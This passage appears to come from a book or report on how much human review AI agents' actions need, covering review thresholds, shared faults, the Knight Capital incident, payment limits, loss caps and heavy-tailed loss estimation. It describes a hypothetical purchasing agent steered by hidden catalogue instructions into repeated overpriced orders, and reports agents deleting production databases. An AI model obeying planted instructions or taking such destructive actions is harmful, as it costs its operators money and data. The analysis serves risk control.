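When a share a of actions goes unreviewed, each unreviewed action does harm of h(1 + βa) on average. Releasing one more adds h(1 + 2βa), because it also makes all the other unreviewed actions slightly more dangerous. A company that compares the average harm with the review cost will therefore release too many actions without review.

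With the book's β of 1.5, the formula gives 0.67 when the harm is a third of the review cost, so reviewers should see a third of the actions. The book gives 0.78, which is the value for a ratio of 0.3 and would mean reviewing only about a fifth.

| Harm as a fraction of review cost (h/c) | Best unreviewed share | Cost per action at the best share | Cost per action with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
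| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.73c | 0.75c |
| One third | 0.67 | 0.78c | 0.83c |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.99c | 2.00c |

With a ratio of one third and no review, the average harm per action is 0.83c. That is less than the cost of a review, so the simple rule would still recommend reviewing nothing, and the company would pay about 7% more than it had to. At a ratio of 0.8, the basic harm is again less than the cost of a review, but letting everything run costs twice as much as reviewing almost everything. At a ratio of 1 or more, it is best to review every action.

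The model is conceptual, and according to the book, nobody has measured β or h for agents in real use. The model also uses the share of unreviewed actions rather than their number, so doubling the number of every kind of action doesn't change the result unless β also rises. β could easily rise if, for instance, twice as many agents work from the same files between human checks.

A second calculation in the same book covers agents that pass work along a chain. If each handover loses 3% of what the user wanted, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten loses about 26%. The book's remedy is to give each agent no more authority than the one before it. The last agent may still misunderstand the task, but the authority the user granted at the start limits the damage it can do.

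### One fault, many actions

The same book describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees at a time. The agent reads a vendor's catalogue page containing hidden instructions to treat a rival vendor as unavailable. It then buys from the only vendor left, at 20% above the market price, forty times before the monthly review. Every order is within the limit, which holds down the cost of each mistake, but the forty orders together could be worth up to 2 million rupees.

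A clerk who misread the page would probably place one bad order, but the agent repeats the mistake whenever the page influences it. Its errors are therefore not independent, so they don't average out over many actions the way independent errors can.

To see what happens without it, suppose that in any month there is a probability q of a fault that affects every action. The average loss per action is μ₁ in a month with the fault and μ₀ in a month without it. Within either kind of month, losses are independent with variance σ². Over N actions, the variance of the average loss has two parts:

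Var(average) = σ²/N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

The first part is ordinary luck within a month, and it disappears as N grows. The second comes from not knowing which kind of month it will be. The overall mean is qμ₁ + (1 − q)μ₀, so a faulty month is above it by (1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀) and a normal month is below it by q(μ₁ − μ₀). The second part is the average of the squares of these distances, weighted by q and 1 − q. It doesn't contain N, so taking more actions can't reduce it. Xu and colleagues give this limit for a pool of insured agents, and use a faulty model update as an example of a shared cause. They conclude that an insurer can't remove such a risk by insuring more customers and needs policy limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support.

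Loss amounts in the running example have infinite variance unless something caps them, so the effect of a shared fault is easier to see by counting harmful actions. The low tier averages ten a month. If they are independent, the typical deviation from that average is about three. A variant with the same average has about five harmful actions in 99 months out of 100, and 500 in the remaining month because of a shared fault. Its typical deviation is about 49. With a hundred times as many actions, the typical deviation would fall to about 3% of the average if errors were independent, but would still be almost five times the average in the variant with the fault.

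This also changes the best threshold. An action in a normal month has a harm probability of about 1 in 200,000, so human review is even less worthwhile than before. In a faulty month the probability is 1 in 2,000, well above the break-even probability of 1 in 3,520. Reviewing every low-tier action that month would cost $5 million and prevent $8.8 million of expected loss. A fixed threshold based on the long-run average of 1 in 100,000 would leave the whole tier unreviewed even in the faulty month, when review is worth the money. Once the company knows there is a fault, though, stopping the agents would be cheaper than reviewing their actions.

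### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. In 2012, one fault in its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. The account below follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

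Knight's router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent each one to the market as one or more smaller child orders. The router's code still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg once a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

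In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Because Power Peg had no working counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

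In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders turned into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion that it hadn't meant to sell. It lost over $460 million.

The average trade was for about a hundred shares and added about $115 to the loss, so no single trade would have looked alarming. There were about 1,500 trades every second, too many for anyone to review. A company that wants to know how heavy its tail is should count losses by cause, because counting by trade would have recorded this one very large loss as millions of small errors.

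Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading started, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. A price limit didn't apply to the 212 parent orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened. The surplus trades went into an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop new orders. Instead, it relied on people watching a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits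 and fell behind when trading was heavy.

If the $6.65 billion of positions had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, the account would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second, with a proportional loss of about $140,000. The actual loss under a connected limit would have depended on how the positions grew and how quickly the router could stop, but even a limit that took a full minute to work would have prevented most of the loss. Knight already had this kind of automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

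Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for different reasons. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would take them past a preset total, and to catch erroneous orders both individually and over a short period.

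### Running totals

A limit on the running total allows actions that are acceptable individually but stops the sequence once they add up to too much. The European Union's rules for electronic payments work this way. Banks and other payment providers normally have to apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two of something the customer knows, something they have, and something they are. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets providers skip this for small payments, within limits.

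| Type of payment | Limit on one payment | Limit since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Online and other remote payments | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |
| Contactless payments in shops | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |

For remote payments, the running limit applies to the payments before the current one. A thief with stolen card details could therefore spend €100 and then another €30, a total of €130, before the provider had to authenticate. If the provider counts payments instead, it can allow five before the current one, so the thief could spend at most six times €30, or €180. Without a running limit, each payment would still be capped at €30, but the thief could keep making payments until somebody noticed.

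The same regulation has a separate exemption based on a risk score. A provider can skip authentication for a larger remote payment if its real-time analysis finds nothing suspicious, the amount is below a set threshold, and the provider's overall fraud rate for that type of payment is no higher than a reference rate. The fraud-rate condition also acts as a check on the total, but more slowly than a counter, because the fraud has to happen and be recorded first.

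These limits are still in force, although the EU is replacing its payment laws. Member states' governments adopted their position on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still had to vote a few days later (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, the new regulation will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, which means 2028 at the earliest.

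The payment limits and Knight's unused position limit are both based on exposure, the amount at stake, so they can work before anyone notices any harm. Exposure is harder to measure for actions without an obvious amount, but a company could still count the records an agent deletes or the messages it sends.

The company could also count known harms. In the variant of the running example with a shared fault, suppose it stops its agents once it has recorded 20 low-tier harms in a month. A normal month has about five, so the count would almost never reach 20 by chance. In a faulty month, the count would reach 20 after a little over a day, and stopping the agents then would prevent 480 of the 500 harms and avoid about $10.6 million in losses. Averaged over all months, the rule would save about $106,000 a month, nearly half of the tier's expected loss, without anyone reviewing actions in advance.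 This assumes that harms are discovered immediately. If they took two weeks to surface, almost half of the 500 would happen before the company recorded any of them.

The company also has to total the losses across everything that a single fault could affect. The EU's limits apply to each customer separately, so they protect against one stolen card much better than against a fault at the bank. If criminals obtained the details of 100,000 customers, they could take €130 from each, up to €13 million in all, without passing anyone's limit. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but no firm-wide total that could automatically stop orders. If a company runs many agents and counts each agent's losses separately, it would miss a bad model update that affected all of them slightly.

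A running total of losses can't prevent a single enormous harm, and when errors are independent, most extreme totals come from one such harm. PocketOS lost its database and backups to one command from an agent, and a running total would still have been at zero when the agent sent it. Apart from catching the action in advance, the only protection is to limit how much damage one action can do.

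## How the shape of the tail moves the threshold

The value of such a limit and the threshold for review both depend on the tail index, α. The break-even probability, c/(rS), contains the mean severity, S, which depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Changing only α, while keeping the low tier's $2,000 minimum loss, the $5 review cost and the 80% catch rate, isolates this effect.

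| Tail index (α) | Median harm | Amount that 1 harm in 100 exceeds | Mean harm (S) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2,520 | $9,280 | $3,000 | 1 in 480 |
| 2 | $2,830 | $20,000 | $4,000 | 1 in 640 |
| 1.5 | $3,170 | $43,100 | $6,000 | 1 in 960 |
| 1.1 | $3,760 | $132,000 | $22,000 | 1 in 3,520 |

From the top row to the bottom, the median rises by about half while the mean rises more than sevenfold. A company that knew only that its typical incident cost about $3,000 would have little idea where to put the threshold. For an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, a $5 review prevents $17.60 of expected loss if α is 1.1 but only $2.40 if α is 3, in which case the company should let the action run without review.

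The mean harm also becomes more sensitive to α as α approaches 1. Lowering α from 3 to 2 raises the mean by only a third, but lowering it from 1.1 to 1.05 nearly doubles the mean, to $42,000. At α = 1.01, the mean is $202,000 and the break-even probability is 1 in 32,320, although the median harm is still below $4,000.

### What a cap does to the mean

These figures assume that a loss can be arbitrarily large. To find the mean under a cap M, start again from the minimum loss and add the area under the curve for larger losses, but stop at M:

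S = m + ∫ (m/x)^α dx, from m to M,

= m + m/(α − 1) × [1 − (m/M)^(α − 1)]

= m × [α − (m/M)^(α − 1)]/(α − 1).

When α is above 1, the term containing M shrinks towards zero as the cap rises, leaving the earlier formula. When α is below 1, that term grows without limit. When α is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, but evaluating the integral directly gives m × [1 + ln(M/m)].

The formula assumes that any harm that would have cost more than M costs exactly M. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) describes this and two other ways to cap a Pareto tail. One rules out losses above M and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The other, which Taleb and Cirillo prefer, is a smooth transformation that squeezes the whole tail below the bound and so avoids a jump in the distribution. With a spending limit, though, we would expect losses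 to pile up at the limit.

The table gives the break-even probability for three tails and three caps.

| Tail index (α) | No cap | $1 billion cap | $1 million cap | $100,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 640 | 1 in 639 | 1 in 634 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 3,520 | 1 in 2,660 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,360 |
| 0.7 | Zero | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 6,100 | 1 in 2,700 |

At an α of 2, a $1 million cap lowers the mean only from $4,000 to $3,996. At 1.1, the same cap roughly halves the mean, to about $11,260. At 0.7, the cap M largely determines the mean. Each tenfold increase in M roughly doubles the mean, so a company that was unsure of its cap by a factor of a thousand would be unsure of its threshold by a factor of about nine.

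A tight cap also makes the tail index less important. With losses capped at $100,000 (last column), the break-even probabilities for these three very different tails differ by at most a factor of about four. A company that can enforce such a cap needs much less certainty about α.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated insurance contracts for AI agents. A $2,000 deductible combined with a $500,000 limit reduced the expected claim by 55% for financial work, where they had assumed a long tail, but by only 7% for coding. However, an insurance limit leaves the customer to pay the rest of the loss, whereas a limit on what the agent can do prevents it.

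### Limits in place of review

In the running example, a $100,000 cap would cut the low tier's expected monthly loss by about 61%, from $220,000 to about $84,800, without requiring any review. The cap is therefore worth having if it costs the company less than about $135,000 a month in storage, administration and obstructed legitimate work.

The cap would also make review less valuable. Without the cap, human review of the riskiest 1% of actions saves $38,000 a month after costs, if those actions hold half of the tier's risk. With the cap, the same review would still cost $50,000 a month but prevent only $33,900 of loss, so the company should drop it. The automated check of every action would still save money, but its net saving would fall from $142,600 to $30,300 a month. The check also makes the cap less valuable. A company that already runs the check would save only about $23,000 more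 a month by adding the cap, assuming that the check catches large harms as reliably as small ones.

A spending limit is the simplest cap, but it only works for actions that have a price. For other actions, a company can restrict the agent's permissions so that it can't take the most damaging ones. If permissions blocked every low-tier harm above $100,000, instead of capping its cost at $100,000, they would remove 68% of the expected loss. The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the live database if its token had only worked in staging.

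An undo window lets the agent act freely and keeps the result reversible for a while. In the earlier example with 1,000 messages and 100 deletions, each deletion had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500,000 harm, and the best policy was to review only the deletions, at a total cost of $2,000. If an undo window reduced the cost of a harmful deletion to $5,000, for the time spent noticing and reversing it, each deletion would have an expected loss of 50 cents. The company could then let everything run at a total cost of $550. Reviewing the deletions would stop being worthwhile once the average harm fell below $62,500.

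Such a window limits losses only from the kinds of deletion it covers. In a Railway support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window didn't cover deletions through the API. Railway closed that gap only after the PocketOS incident.

That change may not cover every way of losing data. Later that year, a customer complained that Railway's own agent had wiped a database (denseflux, 2026, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*). Railway's support bot replied that the company could not restore data after actions by users, including actions the agent took for them. One customer's account and a bot's reply are weak evidence about what Railway can recover.

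How much a gap like this matters depends on how heavy the tail is. If a $100,000 cap covered only nine-tenths of the low tier's harms, it would remove 55% of the expected loss, compared with 61% if it covered all of them. But if α were 0.7, any uncapped route would leave the mean loss infinite. An undo window also doesn't help with corrupted data that nobody notices until the window has closed, and recovering data doesn't reverse the losses from being offline in the meantime.

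### When the mean is infinite

If α is 1 or below, as in the published estimates for cyber losses, and nothing caps the loss, S is infinite and the break-even probability is zero. The rule then sends every action with any chance of harm to a reviewer, even opening a file that has a 1 in a trillion chance of causing harm. It also can't rank actions by expected loss, because the expected loss is infinite whether the chance of harm is 1 in 100 or 1 in a trillion.

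Strictly speaking, the derivation of the rule has also failed, because it compared the average cost of an action with and without review, and both averages are now infinite. Chen and Wang suggest comparing such losses by lining up the two options percentile by percentile and adding up the differences. Review costs $5 more at almost every percentile and saves money only in the extreme tail, but those savings add up to infinity, so review is still the better option for every action.

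Many people would take this as a reason to reject the rule. The company would spend $5 million a month checking a million file reads because of harms that nobody has seen or expects to see. The St Petersburg lottery raises the same difficulty. It pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the average payout, so the average is infinite. Yet Chen and Wang note that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

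Real losses have caps, so their mean is finite. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, as Taleb and Cirillo point out, and a war can't kill more people than there are. But they warn that the cap can be so far above every recorded loss that the data look just as they would if the mean were infinite. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies their method to war deaths. At the lower casualty thresholds it considers, the estimated mean with the cap included is almost three times the average of the recorded wars.

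With a cap, the rule sets demanding but reasonable thresholds. Even with an α of 0.7 and a cap of $1 billion, the break-even probability is 1 in 54,000. The average low-tier action can still run without review because its probability of 1 in 100,000 is below break-even. Reviewing that action would be worth $5 only if the cap exceeded about $7.7 billion.

A firm has to decide whose losses count, because its customers can lose more than it can. If α is 0.7 and a firm with $1 million counts only its own losses, which can't exceed that amount, it should review actions with a harm probability above 1 in 6,100. If it also counts harm to others, up to $1 billion, it should review those above 1 in 54,000.

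Another reply is to change how much each dollar counts. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the value of money grows with its logarithm, so each further dollar matters less. This makes the value of the St Petersburg lottery finite, although other lotteries still have infinite value. For losses it makes the problem worse, because a large loss then matters more than in proportion to its size.

A bound on how bad an outcome can be does help with losses. A company might reasonably treat every loss beyond bankruptcy as equally bad for itself. If it counts losses in full up to that point, it is again using the capped mean, with the bankrupting loss as M. The weakness is also the same, because customers care how far past bankruptcy the damage goes.

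### Charging for the worst outcomes

A company that fears ruin can also keep using the average loss and add a penalty for tail risk. Banks and insurers use two measures of tail risk. The 95% value at risk, or VaR, is the amount that losses exceed only 5% of the time. The 95% conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For a single low-tier harm, VaR is about $30,500 and CVaR is about $335,000, or 11 times as much.

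VaR is finite for any tail, but it doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond it are. CVaR averages those outcomes, so it is infinite whenever the mean is. A company whose harms have an α of 1 or less therefore still needs a cap before it can use CVaR.

Xu and colleagues add λ times CVaR to the expected loss, where λ is the weight given to the tail. The easiest way to apply this is to one action at a time. If an action's harm probability is below 5%, all of its harm falls within its worst 5% of outcomes, so its CVaR is pS/0.05, or 20pS. Its expected loss plus the charge is then (1 + 20λ)pS. With the review cost left outside the charge, the break-even probability becomes

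c/[(1 + 20λ)rS].

With λ at 0.3, one of the values in the study, the threshold falls from 1 in 3,520 to 1 in 24,640. But this charge multiplies every rare harm by seven, whether its tail is light or heavy, so it makes the company more cautious without making it more concerned about extreme losses in particular.

Applying CVaR to the company's monthly total fixes this. A harm then counts

1 + λ × (the chance that its month is among the worst 5%)/0.05

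times. In the running example, about one month in 20 has a low-tier harm above $240,000, and these are roughly the tier's worst months. A harm of that size puts its month among the worst by itself, so with λ at 0.3 it counts seven times. A $3,000 harm has almost no effect on which months are worst. It falls in one of them about 5% of the time, so it counts only 1.3 times.

About 62% of the low tier's expected loss comes from harms above $240,000, so each dollar of that loss counts, on average, as about $4.80. The tier's break-even probability falls to about 1 in 17,000. If the company added a few actions with an α of 3, hardly any of their harms would reach $240,000, and their break-even probability would fall only from 1 in 480 to 1 in 624. The charge now lowers the threshold mainly where the tail is heavy, but it still wouldn't send the average low-tier action to a reviewer.

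The mathematics does not determine λ. Xu and colleagues simulated its effect on an insurer that adds the charge to its premiums. Premiums covered claims and administrative costs in 23.8% of simulated periods when λ was 0.3 and in 79.8% when it was 1, though fewer customers bought the insurance at the higher value.

The charge also affected whether controls such as review were worth having. Without the charge, every simulated deployment was worth insuring when agents ran without controls, and the cost of adding controls reduced that share to 91.6%. With λ at 1, adding controls raised the share from 51.5% to 67.5%.

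### Choosing reviews by expected loss: 1,000 coding runs

In the same study, Xu and colleagues applied a version of the break-even rule, based on expected insurance claims, to 1,000 recorded coding-agent runs from the SWE-smith collection. They assigned each run to a type of customer with its own assets and review costs. Customers using agents only to look things up had average assets of $2,000 and paid $20 per review, while those using them for financial operations had $250,000 and paid $220. They assigned most runs to software companies, which had $35,000 and paid $80.

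They compared the rule with a fixed list that triggered a review for any deletion, database operation or financial action, and with the recommendations of a panel of AI models.

| Policy | Share of runs reviewed | 95% CVaR of the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Fixed list of dangerous tools | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Panel of AI models | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Review when the avoided claim exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

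The rule reduced CVaR by 72% with fewer reviews than either alternative needed. A fixed list treats a deletion the same whether $2,000 or $250,000 is at stake, so it triggers reviews of runs that could not have cost much. The study's risk score does distinguish between kinds of deletion. On its 0-to-1 irreversibility scale, reading a file scores 0, changing a file under version control scores 0.10, a recoverable deletion scores 0.70, and a permanent deletion scores 1.

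However, the dollar amounts are scenarios that Xu and colleagues set with reference to 31 public incidents. They also assumed how much of a loss an intervention would prevent. An expert accepted 295 of 300 sampled labels unchanged, which supports their classification of the runs but not the size of the losses. The rule also selected runs using the same assumed losses used to measure the result, which gave it an advantage over the fixed list. The 72% is therefore good evidence that stakes should influence which runs get reviewed, but it is a poor estimate of how much a real company would save.

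### Why pooling can make things worse

Companies usually deal with losses they can't prevent by sharing them through insurance or another pool. Whether this helps depends on the tail, by the same arithmetic as dividing a task among several agents. If n companies split their losses equally, each is exposed to n times as many losses, but a loss has to be n times as large to cost it the same amount. For rare, independent Pareto losses with tail index α, sharing therefore multiplies each company's chance of a large payment by n × n^(−α), or n^(1 − α), which is a reduction only if α is greater than 1.

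When two companies pool, that chance falls by half if α is 2 and by only 7% if α is 1.1, but it rises by 23% if α is 0.7. With α at 0.7, a pool of ten companies doubles the chance and a pool of a hundred quadruples it.

*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that sharing independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean makes payments above any given amount more likely, even if the shares are unequal or the losses occur only after some rare event. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the shares are equal, each added member makes the pool worse.

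When the mean is finite, sharing identical risks equally can't raise a member's chance of exceeding every payment amount. The mean is the area under the curve that gives those chances, and sharing leaves each member's mean unchanged. Vincent (2025), in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance*, connects this case to the infinite-mean one. Pooling always raises the chance of paying more than a very small amount, because each member contributes to more losses. With a finite mean, a lower chance of exceeding some larger amounts offsets this. With certain infinite-mean losses, pooling raises the chance of exceeding every amount.

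A cap makes the mean finite and so restores some of the benefit. Suppose α is 0.7 and no loss can exceed $1 million. In a pool of two, each company is still 23% more likely to pay more than, say, $300,000. But its share of one loss can't exceed $500,000, so it would pay more only if both companies had a loss at about the same time. A company that could survive losing $500,000 but not $1 million should therefore join, even though it will have more bad months.

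However, the cap on each loss doesn't cap the total. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of reinsurers, which insure insurers. Reinsurance contracts almost always have a maximum claim, but a reinsurer can hold many contracts on the same source of risk. If ten companies agreed to share their losses equally, all ran the same model, and each lost $1 million to a faulty update, each would pay a tenth of the $10 million total, the same $1 million it would have paid alone.

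## Estimating harm rates and severity from few incidents

A company has to estimate p and S from its own records, in which harms are rare and the most expensive kind may never have happened. The harm probability is easier to estimate, because even a record with no harms limits how high p can be. Mean severity depends heavily on losses that are probably missing from the record.

### What a clean record shows about the rate

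Suppose n independent actions run and none of them causes harm. If each had a harm probability of p, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that the company can't rule out is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this bound for small clinical trials. For large n it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After n actions without harm, the company can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. At n = 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical authors have discussed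 the rule since 1975, and regulators expect drug companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

After 100,000 actions without harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 1 in 33,333. If mean severity is $22,000, as in the low tier of the running example, the break-even probability is 1 in 3,520. That is more than nine times the bound, so the company can let such actions run without review. But if α were 0.7 with a $1 billion cap, mean severity would be about $337,000 and the break-even probability would be 1 in 54,000. The same record would then not rule out harm rates between 1 in 54,000 and 1 in 33,333, at which review would be worth its cost.

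Setting 3/n equal to c/(rS) gives the number of clean actions the company needs:

n = 3rS/c.

That is about 10,600 actions in the first case and 162,000 in the second. So how long a clean record has to be depends on how bad one harm would be.

A record too short to justify ending review doesn't show that review is worth its cost. At the low tier's true rate of 1 harm in 100,000 actions, which is well below the break-even rate of 1 in 54,000, a run of 162,000 actions has only about a one in five chance of containing no harms. If one harm occurs, the 95% upper bound on the rate after n actions rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 256,000 actions in total, with no second harm, before it can stop reviewing with the same confidence.

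The rule also relies on somebody noticing the harms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that when a trial records no side effects, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the company notices only half of its harms, a clean record puts an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of noticed harms and 6/n on the true rate.

A clean record for a mixture of actions can also hide a dangerous type of action. If only 200 of the 100,000 actions were deletions, the upper bound on the harm rate for deletions is 3/200, or about 1 in 67, because the other 99,800 actions don't count toward it.

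Shared faults are a harder problem because the actions are then not independent. In the variant of the running example where one month in 100 has a fault that affects everything, the company would need to count months instead of actions. A year without a faulty month contains 12 million actions but only 12 months, so the exact bound on the monthly chance of a fault is 22%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100 would take about 25 years without a fault.

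### Estimating the tail index from the largest losses

For severity, analysts usually estimate the tail index α from the largest recorded losses, then use it to work out how much the unseen losses contribute. The standard tool for estimating α is the Hill estimator. For a company whose six largest losses are $10,000, $12,000, $15,000, $20,000, $35,000 and $80,000, the method uses the smallest as the cut-off, divides the other five by it, and takes the natural logarithm of each ratio.

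| Loss | Divided by $10,000 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| $20,000 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| $35,000 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| $80,000 | 8.0 | 2.08 |

The logarithms add up to 4.61, so their average is 0.92. The estimate of α is 1 divided by this average, or 1.08.

If losses L above a cut-off u follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the chance that one of them exceeds e^y times u is e^(−αy), so ln(L/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The average of ln(L/u) over the observed losses above u therefore estimates 1/α, and its reciprocal estimates α.

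The same fact gives the size of the error. An exponential quantity with mean 1/α also has a standard deviation of 1/α, so an average of k such logarithms has a typical error of 1/√k as a proportion of its value. Inverting it leaves the proportional error roughly unchanged, so the typical error in α is about

α/√k.

With five losses, the standard error is nearly 0.5, so the estimated tail index of 1.08 is too imprecise to be of much use. If the largest loss had been $800,000 instead of $80,000, the estimate would have been 0.72.

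Fifty large losses give a more precise estimate, but still not a precise enough one. A tail index estimate of 1.1 then has a typical error of 0.16 and a 95% range of about 0.8 to 1.4. The mean is 3.5 times the minimum at 1.4 and infinite at 0.8. To rule out an infinite mean when the estimate is 1.1, the company would need about 465 large losses. To know the mean to within about 20%, it would need about 9,600, which would take 80 years at ten a month.

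The estimator also requires choosing k, the number of losses that count as large. Too small a k makes the error large, while too big a k makes the estimate describe ordinary losses, which may follow a different pattern. As a rough guideline, Chen and Wang suggest using the top 1% to 5% of losses. At that rate, collecting 50 large losses would take 1,000 to 5,000 recorded harms, or 8 to 42 years of the low tier's history.

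Analysts usually plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a range over which it barely changes. In Chen and Wang's plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimate settles at around 0.85 with a cut-off near the top 5%. They also mention AT&T stock data for which it never settles. The method can also mislead when losses are not independent, as might happen if several incidents had the same cause.

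### Fitting a generalised Pareto distribution

The Hill estimator assumes that losses above the cut-off already follow a power law. A more flexible method looks at excesses, the amounts by which losses exceed a high cut-off u, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them:

P(L − u > x, given that L > u) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ).

β sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ, and the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/β), a much lighter tail. If ξ is negative, losses have a fixed maximum. The fit can therefore indicate a light tail or a maximum loss, whereas the Hill estimator always produces a power law.

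A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan is the reason for choosing this formula. For nearly any distribution in common use, the distribution of excesses over a cut-off gets closer to this formula as the cut-off rises. The company doesn't have to know the whole distribution, only that its cut-off is high enough.

When ξ is below 1, the average loss above the cut-off is u + β/(1 − ξ). The company can combine this with the average of its smaller losses, which are common enough to average reliably. In the running example, 5% of low-tier harms cost more than about $30,500, and the true values for the excesses are ξ = 0.91 and β = $27,700. Harms below the cut-off contribute about $5,200 to mean severity and those above it about $16,800, for a total of $22,000. If the company estimated ξ at 0.80 instead, its estimate of the tail's contribution would fall to $8,400 and its estimate of mean severity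 to about $13,700.

With 50 excesses, the typical error in ξ is about 0.27, twice that of the Hill estimator, because the data have to determine two parameters instead of one. A common check on the cut-off is to plot the average excess over each possible cut-off and see whether the points form a straight line. Chen and Wang point out that this check doesn't work when the mean is infinite.

### Why the average of past losses is usually too low

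Averaging the losses on record usually underestimates the mean harm when there are few incidents. In a sample of 100 low-tier harms, there is a 90% chance that none cost more than $1 million. Samples with no loss that large average about $10,200, less than half the true mean of $22,000. The sample average is correct in the long run only because the other samples can greatly overestimate the mean.

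Taleb (2020) notes in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that under the "80/20" power law, roughly nine observations in ten are below the true mean. He recommends estimating the tail exponent α first and calculating the mean from it, since α can capture the effect of rare losses that the data don't yet contain.

This method is better, but it can produce an infinite mean. That happens whenever the estimated α is below 1, as it is about one time in six with 100 harms and a true α of 1.1. A known cap on losses prevents this. If no loss can exceed $1 million, the mean is about $27,000 for an α of 0.8 and about $6,600 for an α of 1.4. The company can use that range, even though it spans a factor of four. When there is no reliable estimate, Taleb would take the risk only if something limits the maximum loss.

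Future losses can exceed the largest loss on record. Taleb gives the example of engineers who build a levee to withstand the worst flood so far, although that flood must itself have been worse than any before it. If losses are independent and their source doesn't change, next year's worst loss has an even chance of exceeding last year's. When the tail exponent α is 1.1, losses that exceed last year's worst will average 11 times its size.

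### Measured tails and their biases

Besides their estimates for banking and cyber losses, Chen and Wang collect some for detected fraud and IT projects.

| Type of loss | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Operational losses in eight lines of banking business | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Fraud detected in firms | 0.65 |
| Cost overruns in IT projects | 1 or below in some cases |

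The banking estimates use data that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank regulators, collected from banks. The fraud estimate covers only detected fraud, which could distort it.

Small losses missing from the data have little effect on the tail estimate, because the method discards small losses anyway. But even among large frauds, the larger ones may be easier to detect. If a fraud ten times as large were twice as likely to come to light, a true index of 0.95 would show up as about 0.65. Some of these very heavy tails could therefore partly reflect how people find and report losses.

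Cyber losses have the most detailed public analysis. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) covers 132,126 events between 2008 and 2020, using data from Advisen, which compiles such data for insurers. Only 4,667 events, or 3.5%, had a known loss above zero. Among these, 85% cost less than $2 million, 1.4% cost more than $100 million, and the most expensive 0.5% cost about as much as all the others combined.

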